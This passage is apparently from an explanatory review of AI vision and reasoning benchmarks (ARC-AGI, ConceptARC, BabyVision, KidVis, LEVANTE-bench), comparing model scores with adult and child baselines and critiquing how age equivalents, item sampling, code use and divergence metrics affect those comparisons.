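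The human score depends on how researchers count attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4 on the same 480 puzzles. The 73% counts only the same people's first attempts, so the 91% probably includes later ones. Because o3 also had only one attempt, 73% is the fairer human score to compare it with.

Models may have trained on ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, so Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program for *ConceptARC at Scale* that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They tested open models on 1,600 of these puzzles, supplied as digits, with ten new grids per puzzle. A solver who has found the rule should usually get all ten right. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

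Models also still have trouble with pictures. On *ARCANA* (2026), another set of abstraction and analogy puzzles, most models did worse with pictures and text than with text alone.

### ARC scores in 2026

ARC now has three versions. The original puzzles are called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is a set of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, tests models on all three.

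The model scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column shows how adults did, although they didn't always have the same puzzles as the models.

| Version | GPT-6 (September 2026) | GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% and 98% (two people); 64% on average on a public set |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 95.8% | 66% of attempted answers correct |
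| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.95% | 100% | 42% of attempts at public games completed |

In May 2025, the best model score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%. By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's list had scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The percentages for ARC-AGI-3 have a different meaning. For each level of a game, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took with the median for the people who completed that level. If a model needs more actions than the median person, its score is

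level score = (median person's actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 therefore gets 25% for the level. A score of 100% means the model completed every level about as efficiently as the median person or better. The 42% for adults is the share of attempts in which they finished the whole game, so it isn't on the same scale.

The score also depends on what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the largest GPT-6 model when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The second setup is arguably closer to how people solve the puzzles, since they can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Both scores are far above the 0.5% that the best model achieved in March 2026.

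### Easy for people and hard for AI?

None of the three versions of ARC is still hard for the leading models, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described ARC puzzles as "hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans" as recently as January 2026.

The claim that people can solve ARC puzzles is weaker than it sounds. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved, which doesn't guarantee that most people can solve them. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* likewise calls the games "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people completed each one. It reports 145 completions in 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these public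 games.

Practice may account for some of the models' success. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that companies have probably trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colours for those numbers, although its prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Beger and colleagues found that replacing the digits with symbols such as `!` and `?` lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 from about 79% to 65%. The symbols may be harder for a model to process, but a drop this large suggests that GPT-5.2 had got used to the digits.

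This explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3, because its private games were designed to differ from the public ones. Companies could still have trained models on other games of this kind, but GPT-6 must have learned each new game's rules as it played.

None of the three versions has a child baseline. Chollet and colleagues describe their participants by industry and work experience, and ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 worked with ARC puzzles, but the aim was to help them notice AI's mistakes, not to compare scores.

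The best available figures for children are still those from the museum in Amsterdam, where 9- to 11-year-olds scored 74% on puzzles much simpler than those in ARC-AGI-1. A model that scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would almost certainly beat the children's score if it received their puzzles as digits. ARC Prize also normally supplies the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as digits, so its scores don't show how well a model would do with the pictures the children saw.

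## BabyVision, KidVis and scores stated as ages

Researchers can write out an ARC grid as digits without losing information, but not a tangle of curved lines. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 puzzles that depend on seeing this kind of detail and tests leading models of late 2025 on them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. Children aged 3 to 12 took a small part of the test, which is why people sometimes state the models' results as ages.

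### The puzzles

BabyVision has 22 types of puzzle in four groups, which test spotting small differences, following lines and paths, picturing objects in three dimensions, and recognising patterns. The researchers chose the types by consulting textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example images, searched the internet for similar ones and wrote a question for each image they kept. Two experts had to agree on every answer. So most of the items are new puzzles that resemble children's material, rather than ones children had already solved.

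In one line-tracing item, three crossing lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to a blue, a yellow and a green bin. The solver has to match each object to its bin. Gemini got the newspaper right but swapped the other two, apparently because it switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

In the block-counting items, the solver sees a structure made of cubes and writes down how many there are, including the hidden ones. For example, a cube on the second layer normally has another cube underneath it that also counts.

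One completion item shows a hexagonal structure with a white gap, and the solver must pick the piece that fits. Gemini described each option's outline in words, noting features such as a straight edge or a narrow neck, and chose the wrong piece. A person would more likely imagine each piece in the gap.

These are the scores on some of the types. Each model's score is an average over three runs.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 |
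|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 2.6% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Complete a flat pattern | 100% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Unfold a cube | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| All 388 items | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 30.2% |

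About two-thirds of the questions have no answer options, so a solver who guesses would score only around 10% overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, not much higher.

### Two groups of people, two sets of items

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, completed all 388 items. The children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, came from a single school population and took only 20 of these items, in one 45-minute class period. Since there are 22 types of puzzle, the children's test must leave out at least two.

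The adult score is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. It is exactly 100% on nine of the 22 types, and those nine contain at least 104 items. If all 16 adults had answered each of these items separately, they would have given more than 1,600 answers without a mistake, yet they missed a fifth of the items that required finding two identical figures. Perhaps they shared out the questions, or the researchers combined their answers in some way.

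BabyVision reports Gemini's score of 49.7% and its lag behind six-year-olds in the same sentence of the abstract. The 49.7% is from the full set, but the comparison with six-year-olds is from the 20 items. On those items, Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four items at five points each.

Twenty children per age give a fairly steady average, so the bigger weakness is the number of items. If a model can solve half of all puzzles like these, its score on 20 of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, which is roughly two items. With a different set of 20 items, the gap could easily have been two items or six.

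Gemini was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and most of the others scored well below them. Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, who can't have averaged more than 100%, so it got at most about 80% on the subset. The three-year-olds scored lower still, so they missed at least about one item in five, and probably more. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that even three-year-olds solve the puzzles "effortlessly".

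Some of their mistakes may have had little to do with vision, because questions in the full set average 26 words and few three-year-olds can read. The researchers don't report who read the questions to the children or how the children answered.

### What an age equivalent leaves out

An age-equivalent score is the age at which the average child gets a particular score. To calculate one, a researcher needs the average for several ages and fills in the ages between them:

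age equivalent = younger age + years between the two ages × (score − younger average) ÷ (older average − younger average)

Suppose three-year-olds average 8 out of 20 on some test, six-year-olds 14, ten-year-olds 17 and twelve-year-olds 18. A score of 10 is a third of the way from the three-year-olds' average to the six-year-olds', so its age equivalent is four years. Parents and journalists find age equivalents easy to understand, but specialists in psychological testing have long warned against them.

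One reason is that children of the same age differ a lot. If six-year-olds' scores have a standard deviation of 3, about a sixth of the children get 11 or less. Their age equivalent is four and a half at most, which sounds like a serious delay, although scores this low are not unusual at six. If three-year-olds vary as much, about a sixth of them get 11 or more, so a score of 11 is fairly ordinary at both ages. The scaled scores on a Wechsler test avoid the problem by taking this variation into account.

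One more correct answer also raises the age equivalent by more at older ages. In this example, it adds six months between the ages of three and six, but two years between ten and twelve. An adult who makes two careless mistakes has an age equivalent of 12.

For models, the most serious problem is that equal totals can come from different items. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 finished only four points apart on BabyVision, but GPT-5.2 was 29 points ahead at connecting lines and Doubao was 30 points ahead at completing flat patterns. They would have had similar age equivalents despite quite different weaknesses. A three-year-old with the same total might differ from both, but we can't check because the paper gives the children's results only as averages over the 20 items.

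Most of the tested models got fewer of 20 items right than the average three-year-old at one school, which is a narrower finding than "AI sees like a three-year-old." Gemini scored somewhere between the three- and six-year-olds, and any more exact age would be a guess because nobody tested four- or five-year-olds. These results don't imply that a model would fail the same puzzles as a three-year-old, or that a three-year-old could solve the puzzles a model can. Gemini solved about two-thirds of the logic patterns, and it would be surprising if many three-year-olds could.

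### KidVis and its three children

*KidVis*, also from January 2026, mentions a six-year-old in its title and uses results from a much smaller group of children. It has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. In one, the solver counts body parts on animals that may have the wrong number, such as a cat with five legs. Others involve reading a clock, finding the numbers from 1 to 16 in order in a scrambled grid, picking out a shape hidden among crossing lines, and following a path through a spiral maze.

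The researchers tested 20 models without any training on the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5. The best open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 38.6. The children, aged six and seven, scored 95.3.

The paper's main text gives the number and ages of the children, but not who supervised them or how long they had. All six of the children's published subscores are consistent with each of the three children having answered all 500 questions. At 20 seconds per question, that would take each child nearly three hours, so they probably needed several sessions, and an adult may have kept them going.

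That also means the 95.3 is based on about 1,500 answers, which is enough to establish how these three children did. It is still a weak estimate of the average for six-year-olds, because all the answers come from the same three children. But GPT-5 scored 28 points lower, and other six-year-olds would have to find the tasks much harder than these three did to score that low. It is reasonable to conclude that most six-year-olds willing to sit through the test would have beaten the models of 2025.

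The researchers group the tasks into six abilities. GPT-5 scored highest on memory (82) and lowest on tracking (48). The label "memory" is a bit misleading, because the score comes from counting body parts, completing objects and working out patterns, and the solver apparently has the picture in view throughout. Tracking, which covers the hidden shapes, the scrambled numbers and the paths, was also the weakest ability for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

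The models tested in *BabyVision* also had trouble following lines. Chen and colleagues argue that models turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and lose the exact course of a curve because it is hard to describe. *KidVis* instead suggests that a line may be broken up before the model describes anything, because most VLMs cut an image into small squares and process each one as a unit. Both explanations fit the mistakes, but neither study tests one against the other.

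*KidVis* also argues that larger models don't have better visual perception. In the Qwen3-VL series, the score rose from 34.3 to 38.6 between the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then fell to 36.3 at 30 billion. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall could be due to chance. On BabyVision, the largest model in the same series, with 235 billion parameters, did best. It scored 22.2%, against 13.1% for the model with 8 billion, a modest gain for a model almost 30 times the size.

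### Training on similar puzzles

Chen and colleagues tried to improve one of the smaller models by training it on 1,400 extra puzzles, which they collected in much the same way as the test items. They used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each puzzle ten times, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. The model went through the collection 18 times.

Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, or about 19 more correct answers out of 388. The improvement was largest in completing flat patterns, where accuracy rose from 23% to 45%. Accuracy fell slightly on items about following lines and paths, from 10.8% to 9.6%.

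The researchers suggest that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to reason longer and more systematically in words, which doesn't help it follow a line. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because each type has about 18 items on average, so one item is worth nearly 6 points. The 5-point drop on mazes is about one item, and the 9-point drop on connecting lines is less than two.

The training puzzles were also easier for the model, which solved 34% of them before any training, compared with 13% of BabyVision. Practising easy puzzles might not help much with hard ones. The small gain therefore shows that 1,400 puzzles of this sort weren't enough to improve this model much, but it gives little evidence about what more or harder practice would do.

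### Later scores

BabyVision soon became a standard test that AI companies report when they release a model. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which both report it, also employ some of the paper's authors. The largest set of scores for leading models comes from Kimi (2026), the website for Moonshot's Kimi models, which listed results for five models in July 2026. All five could write and run Python code during the test. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores with and without the use of code in August.

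| Model | Score published | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August 2026 | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | August 2026 | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | – | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 85.7% |
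| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 90.5% |

Claude Fable 5 was less than four points, or about 14 items, behind the adults. It probably no longer has the highest score. In October, for example, Kimi introduced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, and reported gains in every domain. If we count scores with code, the 44-point gap between adults and the best model lasted about half a year.

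Companies have little reason to look for the best settings for a rival's model, so some of these scores may be too low. Others may be too high, because the items have been public since January and could have ended up in training data.

Of the two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the newer one scored more than twice as high without code, so the improvement can't be due to size. A new architecture probably wasn't the main reason either, because Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, according to Qwen, which first released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, probably with and without code. Qwen3.8-27B is a fraction of that model's size and beat both scores without code. Chen and colleagues had expected that progress would probably require new architectures that keep visual detail throughout reasoning. These results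 suggest that better training can achieve a great deal without them.

All the scores in the table are for the full set, which no child has taken, so there is no figure for six-year-olds to compare with Fable 5's 90.5%. The Kimi and Qwen results don't include a separate score for the 20 items that the children solved. The table therefore doesn't show that models went from the level of a three-year-old in January to nearly adult level by July.

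If the 20 items were about as hard for Gemini as the full set, it got around 50% of them right, and the six-year-olds got around 70%. Models that score 85 or 90% would then be well ahead of six-year-olds. But with so few items, the six-year-olds' average on the full set could easily be 60% or 80%. Running a current model on the 20 items would take only a few minutes and give a much better basis for comparison than any of the scores in the table.

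### Is it the same test with code?

A model that can run code can enlarge part of a picture, sharpen the edges or measure a distance in pixels. It can also have a program solve the whole puzzle. To solve a maze, a program can mark the starting point, then keep marking open pixels next to marked ones until it reaches an exit. To find two identical figures, it can subtract one figure from another pixel by pixel and check whether anything is left. Block counting is probably harder to leave to a program, because the solver first has to understand what the drawing represents.

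Some of this resembles what people do. Chen and colleagues point out that people often trace a path with a finger or a pencil, so it would be odd to object when a model enlarges a crossing to see which line goes where. But the maze program replaces the ability the item is supposed to measure, which is following one path among many, so solving the maze this way shows impressive skill without showing visual ability.

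Whether code should be allowed depends on what we want to know. Someone who wants a model to read wiring diagrams cares about getting the right answer, however the model finds it. If we want to compare the model's vision with children's, the score without code is closer to what the children did. The 85.6% for Qwen3.8-27B is better evidence of what the model can do with a computer, and the natural human comparison would be an adult programmer with a laptop.

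Using code can change a model's score a lot. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B were one point apart without code and 15 points apart with it, so almost all of the 15-point gap must come from how well they used the code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.6% without code and Opus 4.8 scored 81.2% with it. Nobody has published Opus 4.6's score with code or Opus 4.8's score without it, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better vision. o3's accuracy on picture versions of ConceptARC puzzles also rose about fivefold when it could use Python.

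Using tools more doesn't always help, though. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on questions about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

Chen and colleagues also gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, which had to draw the answer on the picture, as a child might with a pencil. For a maze, this meant tracing the route. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% of the puzzles right. None of the three solved any of the mazes.

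## LEVANTE-bench and comparison by item and by error

LEVANTE-bench, which Tan and colleagues published in June 2026, compares children and models item by item, which BabyVision's averages do not allow. It compares 309,108 individual answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 with the answers of 22 VLMs to test whether the same tasks are hard for both groups, whether the same items within a task are hard for both, and whether both choose the same wrong answers.

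### Three countries and six tasks

The children's answers come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project that the Jacobs Foundation started to study how children's learning varies. In *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*, Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) describe a plan for research teams around the world to give children the same tasks over several years and share the data. The nine core tasks run on a tablet or computer. According to Kachergis, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks*, a child can do all of them in about an hour.

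Tan and colleagues chose six tasks that suit VLMs and have a simple multiple-choice format. Four of them test vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, and reasoning about what other people believe and feel. The other two are visual puzzles:

- **Matrix reasoning:** the child completes a matrix puzzle by picking one of four pictures.
- **Mental rotation:** the child sees a shape and two candidates. One is the same shape turned to a new angle, and the other is its mirror image. Some of the shapes are flat silhouettes and others are three-dimensional.

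The mirror image makes mental rotation difficult. An F turned upside down is still an F, but a mirrored F can't be turned on the page to match it. Someone who only checks that both candidates have the right parts has to guess between them.

The children did the tasks at school in Colombia (1,020 children), at home in Germany (339) and in a laboratory in Canada (188). The Colombian group is the largest because many of its children did only some of the tasks.

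The researchers rule out comparing the countries with each other, and LEVANTE calls performance gaps between its sites "uninterpretable". Frank and colleagues explain that children at one site worked on tablets in their classroom, while families at another volunteered through an online database and used their own computers or tablets. If the German children scored higher than the Colombian ones, the reason could be the kind of family that volunteers, a quieter room or a bigger screen. Earlier research has also generally failed to find the stricter forms of measurement invariance for children's learning tests across countries.

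This also makes the combined average harder to interpret. About two-thirds of the children are Colombian, and a different mix of countries might have produced a different child baseline. Most of the children presumably did the tasks in Spanish, while the models' main results are for the English versions. The language difference hardly matters for mental rotation, but it could matter for tasks that depend on words, because a word can be easier in one language than in another.

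### Scoring children who saw different items

After a first round of data collection, LEVANTE made its tasks adaptive. The computer now estimates a child's ability during the test and picks the next item to suit, so children don't all get the same items. This spares five-year-olds a series of impossible puzzles and keeps twelve-year-olds from getting bored. But it makes the share of correct answers a poor score, because a five-year-old who is given easy items and an eleven-year-old who is given hard ones might both answer 60% correctly.

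Item response theory deals with this by estimating children's abilities and items' difficulties together, on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the child's ability (θ) and the item's difficulty (δ). LEVANTE adds a guessing floor (g), which is one divided by the number of options:

chance of a correct answer = g + (1 − g) × e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

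Suppose a child with an ability of 0 gets a matrix puzzle with a difficulty of 1 and four options. Ability minus difficulty is −1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the fraction is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 0.27. The chance of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%. For a puzzle with a difficulty of 0, the same child's chance would be 62.5%. Here a higher number means a harder item, unlike the difficulty index in SMART-840.

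The software scores each child by finding the ability level that best fits their right and wrong answers, given how hard the items were. A child who gets 60% of hard items right therefore scores higher than one who gets 60% of easy items right. For mental rotation, the software also accounts for some items separating strong and weak children more sharply than others.

Tan and colleagues then used the formula to estimate each child's chance of answering each item correctly, including items the child never saw. The children's accuracy on a task is the average of these estimates. A six-year-old who never reached the hardest matrix puzzles still counts towards the average for those puzzles, perhaps with an estimated chance only slightly above 25%.

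These estimates depend on the item difficulties, and some of LEVANTE's were poor at first. Xiao (2026), in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong*, reports that 342 mathematics items had only 23 different difficulty values. When LEVANTE recalculated the difficulties and rescored the children, their estimated abilities in mental rotation changed by nearly two points on average. For matrix reasoning, the old and new scores correlated at 0.89. The new matrix scores are probably better, because they correlate more strongly with age (0.50, compared with 0.37 before), and children's reasoning improves with age. But rescoring can't change which items the computer chose for each child.

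Tan and colleagues don't state whether the benchmark uses the recalculated difficulties. If all abilities and difficulties had moved by the same two points, the shift wouldn't matter, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. But if some items had the wrong difficulty relative to others, the correlation between children and models would probably look weaker than it is.

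### Which tasks are hard

Of the 22 models, 19 were open, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were commercial. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a new order each time.

Larger models were generally more accurate. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, and poorly on both visual puzzles. On mental rotation, all the models scored close to the 50% chance level.

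For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its accuracy and the children's across the six tasks. These correlations tended to be higher for larger and more accurate models. The researchers also split the children at random into two halves 1,000 times and compared the halves each time, to find out how high a correlation they could expect. Even the commercial models' correlations with the children were significantly lower than those between the two halves, mainly because the models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on mental rotation.

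Comparing the two halves is a good way to set a realistic standard, but each correlation comes from only six tasks. If we treat these as a sample of all the tasks the researchers could have chosen, a correlation of 0.5 from six points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9, so a different selection of tasks could easily have changed the results.

The tasks also have different chance levels, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for this. A model that scores 40% on matrix reasoning and 50% on mental rotation appears to be worse at matrix reasoning, although only its matrix reasoning score is above chance.

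### Which items are hard

Within each task, the researchers compared how easy each item was for children with how often a model got it right. Each model attempted every item at least ten times, so this comparison is more precise than the similar one in SMART-840, which used single right or wrong answers. The correlations were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models.

When a model does very well or very badly on a task, these correlations are little evidence of how it reasons. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the comparison right, so no items were harder than others for them, and the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation. On mental rotation, the problem is accuracy close to chance. If a model guesses between two options ten times, its accuracy on an item will typically differ from 50% by about 16 points just by luck. Differences between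 items are then mostly noise, so we should expect a correlation near zero, and finding one isn't separate evidence that the model has trouble with different rotations than children do.

Matrix reasoning offers a more useful comparison, because the stronger models were above chance but far from perfect. Weak agreement with children on this task is therefore harder to explain by guessing. The models might solve the puzzles differently, or incidental features, such as small details in a picture, might make certain items harder for them.

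The researchers also compared types of item within a task. In mathematics, children found fractions and multiplication comparatively hard, while models did worst at counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children did better on flat shapes and models did better on three-dimensional ones. This difference could come from small differences in accuracy, because all the models were near chance on the task as a whole.

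### Which wrong answers they choose

To compare the answers that children and models choose, Tan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model chooses each option as often as children do and grows as their choices move apart. For each option, d is the share of children who chose it and m is the share of the model's runs that ended with it. The divergence is the sum over all the options:

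D = Σ d × ln(d ÷ m)

The formula fails if a model never chooses an option that some children choose, because m is then zero. To avoid this, the researchers added 10⁻¹² (a millionth of a millionth) to every share.

Suppose 80% of children answer an item correctly, 20% choose wrong option B, and nobody chooses C or D. These are the divergences for four invented models.

| Model | Correct | B | C | D | Divergence |
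|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes makes the children's mistake | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.89 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.03 |
| Sometimes makes a different mistake | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5.11 |

For the model that is always right, option B adds 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 10⁻¹²), or about 5.2, and the correct option subtracts 0.18. This model therefore looks much less like the children than a model that guesses, even though four out of five children got the item right.

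The size of this penalty depends on the constant the researchers chose. With 0.01 instead of 10⁻¹², the model that is always right would have a divergence of about 0.4 and the model that guesses would have about 0.8, so their order would be reversed.

The penalty also depends on luck. If a model has a 5% chance of choosing option B on each run, there is a 60% chance that it won't choose B in ten runs. The divergence on this item would then jump from almost nothing to about 5. The researchers left out items with fewer than ten answers in a group of children. In a group of ten, one child who taps the wrong picture by accident adds about 2.5 to the divergence if the model never chooses that picture.

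*DevBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, is less affected by this problem. It compared VLMs with children and adults on seven language tasks. It converted each model's internal scores for the options into probabilities, which are never exactly zero, instead of counting the model's answers over repeated runs. Counting answers, however, also works for commercial models whose scores aren't available.

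### Smaller models and less able children

LEVANTE's adaptive tests give harder items to stronger children, so the researchers grouped children by ability and compared the models with each group. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings), the smallest models matched the less able children best, while larger models matched the more able ones. *DevBench* had found a similar pattern in language tasks.

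Accuracy alone could produce much of this pattern, so the pattern doesn't establish that small models make the mistakes of young children. Children who don't know the answer spread their choices over the options, as does a model that guesses, while able children and strong models mostly choose the correct answer. Two test takers can therefore have a low divergence even if they tend to choose different wrong answers.

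One could check this by leaving out the correct answers and comparing only how the wrong ones are distributed. If 60% of children are right and the rest split 20%, 10% and 10% over the wrong options, then the first wrong option accounts for half of their mistakes. A model that shares the children's misunderstanding should also make about half of its mistakes there, whether it is right 30% or 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison, though they have the data for it.

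Matrix reasoning didn't follow the same pattern. Some models matched the children's answers better than others, but most matched stronger and weaker children about equally well. So there is no good evidence here that a small model's mistakes on matrix puzzles resemble those of a younger or less able child.

On mental rotation, the divergences were fairly low for every model and every group of children. This doesn't mean that models and children made similar mistakes, because with two options there is only one possible wrong answer, and the error distribution contains no more information than accuracy does. If 70% of children are right and a model guesses, the divergence is only 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or 0.08, so a model that can't rotate shapes at all would still appear quite similar to children.

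### Mental rotation near chance

Before the main experiment, the researchers tried many ways of asking smaller models to do mental rotation, including hints about mirror images and step-by-step instructions. None reliably got a model above chance. Three models that other researchers had trained specifically for spatial reasoning scored 59.0%, the same score a model would get by always choosing the same position. With the longer reasoning that their developers recommend, their scores fell to between 38.6% and 48.2%.

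The best result in these trials was 62.7%, from a model with 3 billion parameters. The published percentages fit a set of 83 items, so the model would have answered 52 correctly, three more than the 49 it would get by always choosing the same position. The researchers found that its result was not significantly better than chance once they allowed for position.

Other studies suggest that the difficulty lies in carrying out the rotation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of text and asked what it would look like after a half turn. Even models that could read the turned picture when they saw it could almost never predict it from the original. This fits the KiVA results, where telling models the rule did little to help them choose the right picture.

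In *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025), a version of Gemini did nearly as well as people on geometry puzzles shown at 90 degrees. It did worse at other angles, and very badly when the examples in a puzzle had random angles. Rotation made no significant difference to people's performance.

Image models can learn to do mental rotation, however. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers, on pairs of pictures of block figures like those in Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 experiment. Half of the pairs showed the same figure from different directions, and in the other half, one figure was a mirror image of the other. A small additional network learned to use the encoder's numbers to tell the two kinds of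 pairs apart.

When the viewpoint moved around the figure at a constant height, four of the five encoder families tested contained some information usable for mental rotation. The exception was Meta's MAE, which failed at the task altogether. When the viewpoint could also move up or down freely, only the largest version of DINOv3, another Meta encoder, did better than chance. Larger turns were harder for the encoders, as they are for people.

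Tan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that "special-purpose networks can be highly successful" at mental rotation. That overstates the result a little, because the encoders were general-purpose, only the small network was specialised, and most of the encoders failed the hardest version. The small network also learned from about 16,000 pairs for each test, while the VLMs in LEVANTE-bench had no such training.

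But the study offers a possible explanation for the VLMs' failure. An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and Mason and colleagues found that information about an object's orientation was usually strongest in the middle layers and often disappeared towards the end. Many VLMs pass the output of a late layer to the part that handles language. If that output no longer contains the orientation, no prompt can recover it. Nobody has checked whether this happens in the models that Tan and colleagues tested.

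### Prompts, pictures and output limits

Prompts made a much bigger difference on the other tasks. These are some of the results from the trials before the main experiment.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 71.8% | 84.1% | 48.2% |
| Matrix reasoning | InternVL, 2 billion | 38.0% | 41.8% | 17.7% |
| Matrix reasoning | InternVL, 8 billion | 44.3% | 57.0% | 44.3% |

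The same small model's vocabulary scores differ by 36 points between methods. One model's mental rotation scores differ by 63 points, but only because it scored 0% under one method. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the 0% probably came from how that method handled the answers.

No single prompt was best for every model. Telling the InternVL model with 8 billion parameters that it was an expert raised its score on the matrices by 13 points, but the same instruction lowered the score of the 2-billion-parameter version by 20 points. The researchers therefore chose one short prompt for all the models in the main experiment, because it usually gave the best result for whichever model did worst. This is a reasonable way to treat models equally, but it means the scores aren't the best each model could achieve. The prompt trials also didn't include the three commercial models,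 so we don't know how much a different prompt would have helped them.

Output limits may have mattered more for these models. Open models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and commercial models 2,048 (very roughly 1,500 words). The researchers turned on the models' "thinking" mode if they had one, and hidden reasoning usually counts towards such limits. A model that works through a matrix cell by cell could run out of space before giving an answer. In the trials, this happened to models with fewer than 2 billion parameters when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers don't report how often it happened to the commercial models.

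They also resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels. That should be enough to recognise a single large silhouette, but each cell in a nine-cell matrix would be at most about 170 pixels wide. In KidGym, a higher resolution greatly improved one model's counting. If the original mental rotation pictures weren't square and the software stretched them to fit, a shape and its rotated copy would no longer have the same proportions. The researchers don't report whether they preserved the original proportions.

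Children had none of these limits, though they had others, such as a short attention span. The set-up probably can't explain why every model scored near chance on mental rotation but did well on vocabulary and mathematics. It is a more serious concern for matrix reasoning, where a better prompt alone raised one model's score by 13 points.

### Newer models on rotation

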